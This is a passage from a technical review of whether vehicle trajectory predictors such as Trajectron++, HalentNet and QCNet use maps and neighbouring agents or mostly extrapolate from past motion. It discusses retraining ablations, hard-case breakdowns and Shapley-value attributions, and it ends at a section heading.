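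It isn't clear how much the design of the network matters. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that models that plan the self-driving car's own path rely too much on its speed and acceleration, and that the root cause is mixing these with camera features too early. But *Modality Competition* (2022) offers a theory of why a network that combines its inputs late can do worse when trained on all of them together than when trained on the best one alone. Trajectron++ also combines its inputs late, after separate encoders, so keeping motion and scene apart for longer is probably not enough by itself to prevent over-reliance on motion.

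The best-known parallel is visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Ben-Younes and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a banana. The answer is "yellow" 90% of the time, so a model can do well without using the picture. *Tri-PvP* (2026) still finds a bias towards particular inputs in newer models that take in text, images and audio.

The comparison with motion cues has a limit. A question's wording doesn't affect the colour of a banana, so a model given a clear picture loses little by not guessing from the wording. But a car's speed does restrict where it can be two seconds later, so a predictor that ignored speed would lose more.

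### Causal confusion in networks that drive

A related problem occurs in imitation learning, where a network learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that receives images of both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings well by braking when the light is on, but it fails when it drives the car, because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake. A network without the dashboard image has to learn to brake for pedestrians ahead, and it drives better.

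de Haan and colleagues also reproduce a comparison of two networks that drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network that received the car's past positions was better at predicting recorded driving, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When it drove, however, it needed 2.94 interventions on average against 1.30 and had nearly twice as many collisions, though both counts varied widely.

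Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, identify the previous action as a cue that imitation policies often rely on too heavily. If a car waits at a red light for 20 seconds and then drives for 20 seconds, with an action recorded every half second, a policy that repeats the last action is wrong only once in 80 steps, when the light turns green. But a car controlled by that policy would never set off. In six simulated robot tasks, Wen and colleagues found that trained networks repeated their previous actions more than the experts they imitated did, and that the networks that did so most generally performed worse.

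A network is likely to copy the previous action when successive actions are strongly correlated and it can recover the previous action from its input. Both conditions hold for trajectory predictors, which receive the target agent's recent speed and acceleration directly.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, saw the effect in simulated towns. In their training data, a stationary car was nearly always still stationary a moment later, and the trained networks often stopped and failed to restart. The researchers call this the inertia problem. It caused a larger share of failures as the training data grew from 2 hours to 100, and most of the best results came from only 10 hours. They attribute this to larger datasets adding ordinary driving faster than they add variety. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation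 Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that the movement of other vehicles can prompt a stalled car to set off, so these networks don't ignore the scene altogether.

The analogy with trajectory prediction holds for training but not for what happens afterwards, because a network that drives affects its own future inputs. If it keeps the car still, its next input again shows a speed of zero, which is again a reason to stay still. Forecasting another car has no such effect. The other driver sets off at the green light whatever the forecast was, so a predictor that copies past motion is late at every change but corrects itself as soon as the movement appears in the motion cues.

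de Haan and colleagues note that a wrong cause does no harm as long as new data have the same correlations as the training data. A predictor is roughly in that position while it meets familiar traffic. It may not be in a new city, and there is also an indirect loop, because a forecast can change what the self-driving car does and other drivers may respond to that.

Whether the motion input harms a planner may also depend on how the planner is trained. *DriveMLP* (2026) tested the effect of giving one planning network the car's own motion state under two kinds of training. Under imitation, adding this input lowered the driving score slightly, from 54.90 to 53.64. Under reinforcement learning, in which the network practises in a simulator and learns from the results, it raised the score from 78.79 to 90.38. Practice probably helps because the network is trained on the consequences of copying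 the motion input.

### Too little to learn, or a failure to learn it

If a predictor gains little from the scene, either the scene context in the data adds little information about the future once motion is known, or training fails to use the information it adds. In the first case, I(future; context | motion) is small, and the remedy is data with more changes of behaviour. In the second, the remedy is a different network or a corrective loss, and more hours of the same driving could even worsen performance, as they did for Codevilla and colleagues.

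Some evidence suggests that the data encourages reliance on motion. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes AD-MLP, a planner that uses the car's own motion and a navigation command, without cameras or lidar. It was competitive on nuScenes but failed on the Bench2Drive benchmark, whose developers attribute the difference to a smaller share of straight driving. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, however, because Bench2Drive also tests planners in closed loop, where copying past motion does more harm.

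Most of the evidence that training can miss useful information comes from other fields. The digit experiment shows that a network can neglect an informative feature and that changing the training can recover it from the same data, but it doesn't show that trajectory predictors neglect informative features too.

Both explanations can be true. If context adds little on average, it produces a weak gradient, and training may miss even that small gain. The important measure is then how much of the available gain a predictor achieves. In the averaging example, a predictor that used the scene to cut its error from 1.55 metres to 1.50 would have achieved 0.05 metres of a possible 0.55. With real data, nobody knows the best possible error.

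If one model gains much more from context than others do on the same data, the context must contain useful information. If no model gains much, the information may still be there, because the models could all share the same fault. The comparison should also score the hard cases separately.

A network can also extract the information and then make little use of it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Alpamayo-1.5, a planner that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion. A linear decoder could detect an obstacle in the lane almost perfectly from the planner's internal image features. Yet in every test scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the planner produced paths that ran into it. Many of its paths did brake, but too late. Intervening on the last stage of the planner's computation, without retraining it, made it brake in time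 more often, so it was capable of the right response. If trajectory predictors can fail in the same way, finding the map or a queue of cars encoded inside one wouldn't show that its forecasts depend on that information.

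## Retraining predictors without the map and the neighbours

What a network encodes about the scene is useful only if it improves the forecasts. Researchers usually check this by training the same network twice on the same recordings, once with all its inputs and once as a blind model, without the map and neighbours, and scoring both on the same target agents.

The blind model needs its own training because removing the map from an already trained predictor gives it an input unlike anything in its training data, and this alone may raise its error. A network trained without a map from the start learns to predict as well as it can from motion cues.

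### What the gap between the two models measures

The difference in error between the two models is not simply the value of the scene. Suppose both train by lowering their negative log-likelihood. Each model's loss is then the loss of an ideal model with the same inputs, plus some excess because no real network learns perfectly. The two ideal losses differ by the conditional information, so

gap = I(future; context | motion) + excess loss of the blind model − excess loss of the full model.

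In the earlier traffic-light example, the colour of the light adds 0.24 bits to what motion provides. Suppose the blind model falls 0.05 bits short of its ideal, while the full model, which has more to learn, falls 0.20 bits short. The measured gap is then 0.24 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.09 bits. We can't tell from this gap alone whether the light is uninformative or the full model uses it badly.

An ideal model given the map and neighbours can't do worse than an ideal model without them, because it could always ignore them. If a real model with this context scores worse than the same model retrained without it, either it learned the task less well or the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

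### Trajectron++ and HalentNet on nuScenes

Ben-Younes and colleagues made this comparison for Trajectron++ and for HalentNet, which adds a second network that learns to tell real trajectories from generated ones. Their blind versions lose the map and the neighbours together. The test set has 9,041 cases, each of them one vehicle at one moment. These are the results at six seconds, with distances in metres:

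| Model | ADE, most likely path | FDE, most likely path | Off-road rate, most likely path | ADE, whole distribution | Off-road rate, whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ with context | 3.65 | 10.45 | 23% | 4.15 | 29% |
| Trajectron++ blind | 3.80 | 10.94 | 27% | 4.46 | 36% |
| HalentNet with context | 3.29 | 8.83 | 28% | 3.98 | 25% |
| HalentNet blind | 3.17 | 8.64 | 27% | 4.13 | 29% |

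The map and the neighbours together lower the ADE of Trajectron++ by 0.15 metres, or 4%. The difference is at most 0.01 metres over the first three seconds. HalentNet's most likely path is more accurate without context, by 0.12 metres. Ben-Younes and colleagues conclude that both models make little use of the scene and forecast mostly from motion cues.

The last two columns show results averaged over 2,000 paths sampled from the whole distribution. Here context lowers the ADE of Trajectron++ by 7% and that of HalentNet by 4%, and both models leave the road less often. This is arguably the fairer test, since training shapes the whole distribution and not just the most likely path. On this test HalentNet does better with context, although its single most likely path is better without it.

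Chance may also contribute to these differences. A network trained twice from different random starting weights ends up with somewhat different errors, and Ben-Younes and colleagues give one figure per model with no measure of that variation. It could account for all of HalentNet's 0.12 metres and Trajectron++'s 0.15 metres. Trajectron++ does better with context in every column of the table, but this is weak evidence against chance because all the columns come from the same two trained networks.

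Without context, HalentNet's ADE is 0.63 metres lower than Trajectron++'s, although both models receive the same inputs. The change of training method therefore lowered ADE about four times as much as adding the whole scene did for Trajectron++. The gap also shows that Trajectron++'s score without context greatly underestimates how accurately a model can predict trajectories from motion cues alone.

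Ben-Younes and colleagues also measured how early the forecasts of a future position come within a set distance of the truth and stay there, and these results are perhaps the strongest sign of neglect. With a margin of 1 metre, Trajectron++ scored 2.11 both with and without context, where higher is better. With a margin of 5 metres, it scored 4.22 with context and 4.17 without. HalentNet scored higher without context at the smaller margin, with 2.28 against 2.07. On average, then, the scene did almost nothing to help these models predict positions earlier.

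### The hardest cases

The same study also makes it possible to check whether these averages hide a large benefit in a few cases. Ben-Younes and colleagues ranked the test cases by how badly a Kalman filter predicted them. A Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating an object's position and speed from noisy measurements, and it forecasts by carrying that motion forward. The cases it gets most wrong are those in which the vehicle stopped doing what it had been doing. The final errors of Trajectron++ at six seconds, in metres, were as follows:

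| Cases | Blind | With context | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 1% | 15.80 | 13.12 | 17% |
| Hardest 2% | 15.58 | 12.69 | 19% |
| Hardest 3% | 14.97 | 12.25 | 18% |
| All | 10.94 | 10.45 | 4% |

Context reduces the error by 2.68 metres in the hardest 1% of cases and by 0.49 metres overall. Ben-Younes and colleagues use these results to compare training methods and don't discuss this pair of models. But the pair qualifies their main claim, because Trajectron++ does use the scene, and the scene improves its predictions most where motion cues fail.

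The ranking relies on the recorded future, so it could unfairly favour one model. A model that extrapolates less firmly will do better when a vehicle changes its behaviour and worse when it doesn't, even if it has no better information. Trajectron++ with context doesn't seem to lose accuracy on the easier cases. The hardest 3% of cases contribute only about 0.08 metres of the 0.49-metre average reduction in final error, so its error in the other 97% must be lower by about 0.4 metres on average.

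The sample is small, though, since one per cent of 9,041 is 90 cases, and some of these may be the same vehicle half a second apart. If the difference between the two models' errors had a standard deviation of 10 metres, the standard error of the mean difference would be 10/√90, or about 1.1 metres. The gap would then be two and a half standard errors, or four and a half over the hardest 3%. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

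An error of 13 metres is still very large. CAB, a version of Trajectron++ trained to move away from blind forecasts, reduced this to 12.13 metres on the same 1% of cases, so the original model may not have used all the information in the scene. HalentNet with context beat Trajectron++ by 1.62 metres overall but was a metre worse on the hardest 1%, at 14.12 metres, so a lower average error doesn't guarantee better forecasts when drivers change what they are doing. The study doesn't report a hard-case score for blind HalentNet, so it's unclear whether context helps the model there too.

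More recently, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between steady and changing motion. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* studies predictors whose map comes from the car's own cameras and is therefore unreliable in places. They compared a predictor that receives only this map with one that also receives an estimate of the uncertainty at each point on it. They grouped the nuScenes cases by how much the vehicle's turning changed between the past two seconds and the next two.

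In the 52% of cases where the turning barely changed, the extra information made the forecasts very slightly worse, with a minADE of 0.349 metres against 0.347 without it. It improved the forecasts in the groups where the turning changed more. Zhang and colleagues then added a small network that weighs the two forecasts against each other for each case, so that forecasts of steady driving no longer get worse.

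Both predictors in that comparison had a map, so the comparison measures the value of knowing the map's weak points rather than the value of having a map. The grouping also considers only turning, so a car that brakes hard on a straight road counts as steady, even though a stop line or a queue would matter there.

*Frozen LLMs as Map-Aware Spatio-Temporal Reasoners for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tests predictors built on the language models LLaMA2 and LLaMA3, using the vehicle's own motion alone, motion plus neighbours, or motion plus neighbours and map. Errors are lowest with all three inputs, but the map's benefit becomes apparent only at longer forecast horizons.

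### Ablations by the models' own developers

Trajectron++ had already tested the effect of removing only the map in 2020, keeping the neighbours in every version. On nuScenes, the error of the most likely path four seconds ahead was 2.20 metres with the map and 2.17 without it. The log-likelihood was also slightly worse with the map. The only improvement was that fewer forecasts crossed a road boundary, 7.6% instead of 8.1%. These results gave reason to suspect that the map contributed little to vehicle forecasts.

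The map helped much more with pedestrians. In a scene on a university campus, a simple map of obstacles cut the share of forecasts that ran into an obstacle from 4.6% to 1.0%. Among pedestrians close to an obstacle, the rate fell from 21.5% to 4.9%. So the design can learn from a map. This map may have been easier to learn from because it records only whether a spot is blocked, whereas a driver's use of lanes and crossings depends on where the driver is going.

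Trajectron++ can also benefit greatly from information about a neighbour. One version received the self-driving car's planned path as an extra input. At four seconds, the final error for the other vehicles fell from 2.09 to 1.50 metres, and boundary crossings fell from 7.6% to 4.2%. In recorded data the plan is presumably the path that the car went on to drive, which reveals something about the traffic around it. If the self-driving car is about to stop in a queue, for example, the car in front of it probably is too. This is more information than a predictor usually has about a neighbour, but the network did use it, unlike the pedestrian networks in the earlier study by Schöller and colleagues, which gained nothing from their neighbours' true futures.

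A different design gained more from the map. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (Messaoud, Deo and colleagues, 2020) puts the map and the neighbours' motion on one grid, so a pedestrian beside a crossing can affect the forecast differently from one elsewhere. The model, MHA-JAM, has 16 attention heads, each of which learns which parts of the grid to weigh most and produces its own trajectory.

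Messaoud and colleagues trained one version of their model with neighbours but no map and another with the map but no neighbours. The version without the map did poorly on minADE, off-road rate and the share of cases in which every predicted path missed the true one by 2 metres or more. The full model, which used both, did best, so the neighbours helped too. It also did better than a version that attended to the map and the neighbours separately, especially in keeping to the road.

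However, MHA-JAM's most likely path has an ADE of 3.77 metres, no better than the physics oracle's 3.69 in the same comparison. MHA-JAM does outperform Trajectron++ on the best of its ten most likely paths, with an ADE of 1.24 metres against 1.51, and on off-road rate, with 10% against 25%. A map can show that a car may go left or straight on without showing which the driver will choose. A model that clearly benefits from the map can therefore still tie with the oracle on its most likely path, so such a tie is weak evidence of neglect.

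*AgentFormer* (2021) tests a model that processes all agents and time steps together in one attention network, with and without the map, on nuScenes at six seconds. Adding the map reduced the ADE of the best of five paths from 1.97 to 1.86 metres (6%) and the final error from 4.21 to 3.89 metres. With ten paths, it reduced the ADE from 1.58 to 1.45 metres (8%). Replacing the model's special form of attention with the ordinary kind raised the five-path ADE to 2.02 metres, a slightly larger increase than removing the map caused.

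All of these results come from nuScenes, apart from the campus scene. The map probably helps more on Argoverse and Waymo data, because their creators selected for interesting behaviour. *Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the team behind the first Argoverse found that detailed maps can improve accuracy. The amount of data may also matter, because a network needs many examples to learn which lane or stop line is relevant to which car. The nuScenes benchmark has 32,186 training cases, while Argoverse 2 has about 250,000 scenarios.

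### Richer maps

If current predictors made full use of their maps, a better map might improve their forecasts. Demmler and colleagues tested this with QCNet, a transformer model from the top of the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, on their own recordings from Stuttgart and Sunnyvale. They trained one version with the kinds of input found in Argoverse 2 and five more with different additions, including speed limits, parking lanes, stop lines, vehicle size, and the distance to crossings and traffic lights.

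The minADE over six paths was 0.47 metres for all six versions. In one scene, a car approached a roundabout and the recording ended before it entered. The version without stop lines was more likely than the version with them to predict that the car would stop at the entry rather than drive in.

Demmler and colleagues suggest that QCNet may already infer the extra facts from its basic inputs, or may be unable to use them. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't measure how much QCNet relies on the basic map, because they never removed it. The first explanation is plausible for stop lines, which are often easy to guess from the lanes at a junction. It is less plausible for speed limits, but there the target agent's current speed already provides most of the information needed.

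If the additions do nothing, the differences among these six versions are mostly noise and give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The ADE of the most likely path ranged from 0.99 to 1.01 metres and the final error from 2.37 to 2.42 metres, a spread of about 2%. Trajectron++'s 4% gap would probably be real if its results varied as little, but it had fewer training examples, so they may well vary more.

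Results in the same study hint that QCNet's use of the map depends on how familiar the road is. A version trained only on Argoverse 2 had a minADE of 1.04 metres on the new recordings, against 0.47 for a version trained on them. In a roundabout, which is rare in Argoverse 2, the first version had trouble keeping its predicted paths on the road, although the map showed where the road went. The map does not account for all of the extra error, because the new recordings also include speeds of up to 150 km/h, about twice the top speed in Argoverse 2.

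### Predictors designed to work without a map

Detailed maps are expensive to build and go out of date, so several groups now design predictors that don't need them. "Map-free" can mean two different things, so the success of these predictors doesn't necessarily show that the map is unnecessary.

*Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor that receives only past trajectories, including those of neighbours. It separates each trajectory into a smooth trend and short-lived deviations, so that a slight swerve isn't obscured by the overall movement. It then estimates where each vehicle is heading and uses those estimates to predict how the vehicles will affect one another.

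Xiong and colleagues report competitive accuracy without a map, but they note that, without lanes, the model can't easily distinguish whether two cars in a given relative position are about to merge, cross, follow one another or separate. The map therefore also helps a predictor to interpret the neighbours.

By contrast, *SIPTraj* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that has no stored map but receives camera and lidar data. It turns these into a top-down picture of the surroundings, in which road edges and lane markings may be visible. On nuScenes and Argoverse 2 it outperforms strong predictors that have a map. This isn't evidence that the scene is unnecessary, because SIPTraj still gets information about the scene from its sensors. It also differs from the other predictors in many other ways, such as feeding the target agent's speed, acceleration and turning into every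 layer of its decoder. Comparing it with them therefore can't isolate the effect of the map the way comparing two versions of the same network, trained with and without the map, can.

### Neglect or dependence

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similarly small gaps. In *Beyond ADE and FDE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluated AgentFormer on nuScenes and found an ADE of 1.86 metres with the map and 1.98 without it, and a final error of 3.89 metres with the map and 4.21 without it. They conclude that current models show a "dangerous over-reliance" on maps. The reduction in ADE is 6%, similar to the 4% and 7% that Ben-Younes and colleagues obtained for Trajectron++ and regarded as a sign of neglect.

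The two groups judge the gap by different standards. Ben-Younes and colleagues compare it with what a good predictor could gain from the scene, and 4% looks far too small. Liu and colleagues want a predictor that works equally well without a map, because maps may be missing on rural roads or wrong at construction sites, so they count any loss as a weakness. Both could be right about the same model if it gained less from the map than it should and still got worse without it.

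But under the second standard, a predictor could pass only by gaining nothing from the map. Liu and colleagues measure dependence by subtracting the error with the map from the error without it and dividing by the square root of the error without it. They treat any positive result as a sign of dependence, so a predictor that improved its use of stop lines would look worse. The score also changes with the unit of length (it would be ten times higher in centimetres), so it isn't obvious whether a value of 0.08 is small or large.

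It also matters whether Liu and colleagues retrained the model without the map. They describe preparing two versions of each scene, with and without the map, but don't say whether they retrained. They report predicting 20 paths over three seconds, but their overall errors are within about 0.01 metres of those in *AgentFormer* for five paths over six seconds, so they most likely used that paper's two separately trained models.

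If so, the figures are for a model that had learned to predict without a map, and they can't show what would happen to a car whose map suddenly failed. If they didn't retrain it, an increase in error of only 6% without the map would suggest that the model still predicts rather well. Neither reading supports the word "dangerous". Their example scenes are more worrying, since some forecasts at junctions run into other vehicles when the map is missing. In the two worst scenes, though, the forecasts also lead to collisions when the model has the map.

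Their breakdown by type of road is useful in its own right:

| Road | ADE without map | ADE with map | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.95 m | 1.82 m | 6% |
| Curved | 2.43 m | 2.26 m | 7% |

The map's proportional gain is nearly the same on bends and straight roads (8% on both for final error), although one would expect it to help far more on bends. A car's yaw rate may already reveal the curve, or the model may not follow lane lines very closely. These figures need some caution, because the gaps of 0.13 and 0.16 metres are both larger than the overall gap of 0.12 metres. That is impossible if the two groups make up the whole test set and the averages are computed in the same way.

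The benefit of the map also varied somewhat with the number of agents. The map lowered the ADE by 6% in scenes with four to eight agents and by 8% in scenes with nine or more. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra vehicles can mislead the model and that the map helps it identify the relevant ones, much as Xiong and colleagues argue. However, the gain was also 7% in scenes with only one agent, so it does not rise steadily with traffic.

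### What retraining leaves open

If the full model clearly and repeatedly outperforms the blind model, which is retrained without the map and neighbours, that is good evidence that the full model uses the scene, since only it receives those inputs. The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence that it ignores the scene. The full model might predict a bend from the lane lines while the blind model predicts it equally well from the yaw rate. The gap would then be zero, but the full model would still go wrong if the map were out of date, and the blind model's score would not reveal this.

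The gap also combines gains and losses. As in the earlier averaging example, many small losses in easy cases can cancel large gains in hard ones. A model that uses the scene in every case, and usually predicts worse because of it, can therefore show as small a gap as a model that ignores the scene. Ranking the cases by difficulty can reveal the gains, but not how the scene misled the model in the other cases.

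Ben-Younes and colleagues removed the map and the neighbours together, so the separate contribution of each is unknown. Measuring these contributions requires four models: one with neither input, one with only the map, one with only the neighbours, and one with both. The two inputs may add little separately but a good deal together if the map is needed to interpret the neighbours. Each model should also have its own settings, such as network size and training time. Developers normally tune these for the full model, and a model without the map and neighbours may do worse than it could if it uses the same settings, which would exaggerate the value of context.

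The main limitation is that the blind model is a different network from the one that would run in the car. Its score can show how well a predictor might do without the scene, but finding out which inputs the full model used for a particular forecast requires measurements on the full model itself.

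## Measuring how much each input contributes to a trained predictor

Researchers can measure how much a trained predictor relies on each input by removing inputs one at a time, without retraining it, and recording how much worse its forecasts get. This method can miss the contribution of inputs that carry the same information. If two stationary cars ahead of the target agent both show that the road is blocked, removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, so both appear useless. Shapley values avoid this problem by testing each input in combination with every subset of the others.

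### Sharing credit between inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's total costs or earnings among its members, called players. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a procedure in which the players join the group one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in the total when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For a predictor, the players are the inputs and the total is some measure of how the model behaves.

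Let *N* be the set of all *n* inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's score when it receives only the inputs in the subset *S*. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The second bracket is the change in score when *i* joins. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

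Take a car that follows another car, with two inputs, its own past and the car in front. Suppose the forecast has an average error of 20 metres with neither input, 4 metres with the past alone, 18 metres with the neighbour alone and 3 metres with both. If *v* is minus the error, helpful inputs get positive credit:

| Order of joining | Credit to own past | Credit to neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Past, then neighbour | 20 − 4 = 16 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
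| Neighbour, then past | 18 − 3 = 15 | 20 − 18 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15.5 | 1.5 |

The two values add up to 17 metres, the whole drop in error from 20 to 3. The values always add up to the whole drop, however many inputs there are, and an input that never changes the score gets a value of zero.

### The social interaction score

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) adapted Shapley values to trajectory prediction in *You Mostly Walk Alone*. They credit each input for its effect on the forecast's accuracy rather than on the forecast itself, so a neighbour that changes the prediction without improving it gets no credit. They measure accuracy by negative log-likelihood, except for PECNet, which they score by minADE because it outputs sample paths without probabilities.

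The method needs a rule for what the network receives when an input is absent. Zeros or average values still pass the network a signal. Makansi and colleagues instead remove a neighbour by cutting its link to the target agent in the model's interaction graph. They can't remove the target agent's own past this way, so they replace it with the past of an agent that stood still. Neither change requires retraining the network.

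Every scene has different neighbours, so there is no fixed list to average over. The researchers instead take the highest Shapley value among the neighbours in each scene, and call the average of these maximums over all scenes the social interaction score. They chose the highest value because usually only a few neighbours affect the target agent. If three neighbours have values of 0.4, 0 and −0.1, the scene counts as 0.4, whereas a plain average would give 0.1.

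As a control, they add an agent taken from another scene or time. If a model can distinguish real neighbours from random ones, this agent's value should be near zero and that of the most influential real neighbour should be higher. They acknowledge that a random pedestrian could matter if it happened to be placed in the target agent's path.

### Streets and basketball courts

Makansi and colleagues tested Trajectron++, PECNet and another graph-based predictor, Social-STGCNN. They also built Trajectron++Edge, which has a deeper encoder for motion history and links each neighbour to the target agent separately, whereas Trajectron++ adds up all neighbours of the same type. They used data from ETH-UCY (1,536 pedestrians in five scenes), the Stanford Drone Dataset (pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles on a campus) and nuScenes.

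On all three, the target agent's own past got most of the credit. The social interaction score was close to zero, and a random agent scored almost the same as the real neighbours. The researchers also cut all the neighbours at once while keeping the past, with these effects on minADE:

| Data | Trajectron++, with neighbours | Trajectron++, without | Trajectron++Edge, with neighbours | Trajectron++Edge, without |
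|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | 0.30 m | 0.31 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Stanford Drone | 1.35 m | 1.35 m | 1.39 m | 1.39 m |
| nuScenes | 0.49 m | 0.49 m | 0.26 m | 0.26 m |
| Basketball (no unit given) | 4.86 | 6.62 | 4.78 | 7.49 |

Trajectron++Edge has about half the error of Trajectron++ on nuScenes, and it keeps this advantage without neighbours. The improvement must therefore come from something other than neighbour information, perhaps the deeper history encoder.

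The last row is from SportVU, a dataset of player and ball positions in professional basketball games. Removing the other players and the ball raises the error by 36% for Trajectron++ and 57% for Trajectron++Edge. Real players also get much more credit than a random one. In one fast break, the ball and three players get most of the credit, the target player's own past has little influence, and a player running the other way makes the forecast worse.

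Some of the increase in error could come from unfamiliar input, since every basketball scene in training has ten players and a ball. But Makansi and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they replaced players with random ones from other games instead of removing them, so the networks seem to have learned how players affect one another.

This result shows that the architecture can learn interaction, which makes the data a more likely explanation. Makansi and colleagues suggest that interactions in the street datasets are rarer than in basketball and of a different kind, because pedestrians mostly try to avoid each other, while basketball players have to respond to each other. When they retrained Trajectron++ on ETH-UCY without neighbours, its average minADE stayed at 0.30 metres.

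However, the basketball result doesn't rule out the training method as a cause of the neglect of neighbours. In basketball, other players affect almost every movement, so ignoring them greatly increases prediction error and the training signal is strong. On a street, the signal may be too weak for the usual method but strong enough for a better one to learn from. A more direct test is to check whether other predictors become more accurate when they use the neighbours in nuScenes.

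### Helpful and harmful neighbours in newer predictors

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, calculated Shapley values for individual neighbours in more recent predictors. With 24 neighbours there are nearly 17 million subsets to test, so they estimated the values from a random sample of orders. They then scored each predictor with all neighbours, with only those whose values showed that they helped, and with none. These are the resulting minADE figures in metres, averaged over several training runs and scored on the best of five paths for nuScenes:

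| Predictor | Data | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.203 | 1.106 | 1.317 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.604 | 1.560 | 1.913 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo, two target agents | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Removing the neighbours raises the error by 9% (QEANet) to 28% (MTR), so all of these predictors use them. The two nuScenes results suggest that the dataset contains useful information about neighbours that Trajectron++ failed to learn. The failure is therefore more likely to come from the model or its training than from the data.

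The evidence isn't conclusive because Jost and colleagues removed the neighbours without retraining, so unfamiliar input may again explain part of the increase in error. MTR's error varied about three times as much between training runs without neighbours as with them, which one might expect from a network given a kind of input it never trained on.

Their main finding is that many of the neighbours make the forecast worse. Their figures only partly support their conclusion that the helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel out. In QEANet, the harmful neighbours undo 46% of the gain from the helpful ones on minADE and 67% on negative log-likelihood. In MTR, the harmful neighbours undo only about 3% of the minADE gain.

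Part of the benefit of keeping only helpful neighbours also comes from the selection itself, which uses the recorded future. Even if neighbours shifted the forecast at random, some shifts would bring it closer to the truth, and keeping only those would lower the error. The same applies to a result for pedestrians in *Selective Social-Interaction via Individual Importance for Fast Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), which masked each person in turn and kept the most accurate forecast for each scene. These forecasts were more accurate than those made with everyone included.

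A comparison between training runs is more convincing. When Jost and colleagues ran a single trained QEANet five times with different random samples, mostly the same neighbours helped each time. But when they trained QEANet five times from different random starting points, the neighbours that helped varied between the five networks almost as much as they would by chance. If a coin toss decided whether a neighbour helped each network, all five results would match for only one neighbour in 16. The harmful effects were also much weaker on the training scenes than on new ones, which suggests that the networks had memorised incidental details of the neighbours they trained on.

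QEANet therefore does use neighbours, but which of them improve a forecast seems to depend largely on random variation in training. In MTR, neighbours that people had labelled as relevant were only slightly more likely to improve the forecast than chance would predict. This is a misuse of context, which differs from the neglect that Makansi and colleagues describe.

The social interaction score couldn't have revealed this fault, because it counts only the most helpful neighbour in each scene. The score would be above zero even if the effects of helpful and harmful neighbours cancelled out. For Trajectron++ on nuScenes, both the score and the effect of removing all neighbours were near zero. Together, these results are good evidence that the model benefits little from neighbours on average.

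### Adding the map

Makansi and colleagues measured the contributions of the past trajectory and the neighbours, but not the map. Their claim that the models use only the past trajectory therefore goes further than their evidence. They suggest that researchers could add the map to the interaction graph as a node and compute its Shapley value.

Ben-Younes and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the map, the neighbours and the vehicle's own state. In Trajectron++, the vehicle's state had by far the largest value. The map and the neighbours had much larger values in CAB, the version trained to move away from blind forecasts, than in Trajectron++. The results are shown as pictures of a few selected scenes, so it isn't clear how typical the results are.

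Their values also differ in measuring each input's contribution to the distance between the start and the final predicted point, whether or not the prediction is right. A vehicle's speed largely determines how far it will go, so its state was almost certain to contribute most. The map often affects direction instead. In the earlier example of a car on a bend, the straight-line forecast was 60 metres long, while the path ended 56.5 metres ahead and 17.5 metres to the left, which is 59.1 metres from the start. If the map had caused that change, it would have moved the end point by about 18 metres but changed the distance by less than 1 metre.

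Measuring the change in the whole path would avoid this problem. *What Do They See?* (2026) does this for a driving model that plans from camera images. The method removes an object from the image and compares the new set of paths with the original set, both averaged over the whole horizon and at the end point. It avoids best-of-several scores such as minADE because a single path can come close by luck. The comparison detects any influence, including harmful influence, but can't show whether an object made the forecast more accurate.

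*Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (2024) found almost the reverse of what Makansi and colleagues found. It adapts their method to a predictor for Waymo data whose inputs include a map and traffic lights, and ranks the map as the most important input and the target agent's own history as the least. The paper attributes this ranking to the history and the map containing much of the same information.

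Shared information can't be the whole explanation, because Shapley values split the credit for it evenly. If either input alone cuts the error from 10 metres to 2, and both together also give 2, each gets 4 metres of credit. Something else must favour the map, perhaps the fact that the Waymo data includes only one second of history. The ranking also changes with the type of scene. History becomes important when vehicles turn, and the study links this to gaps in the map's lines at junctions. At the least, the dominance of motion cues in Trajectron++ doesn't carry over to every predictor.

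### How the baseline affects the result

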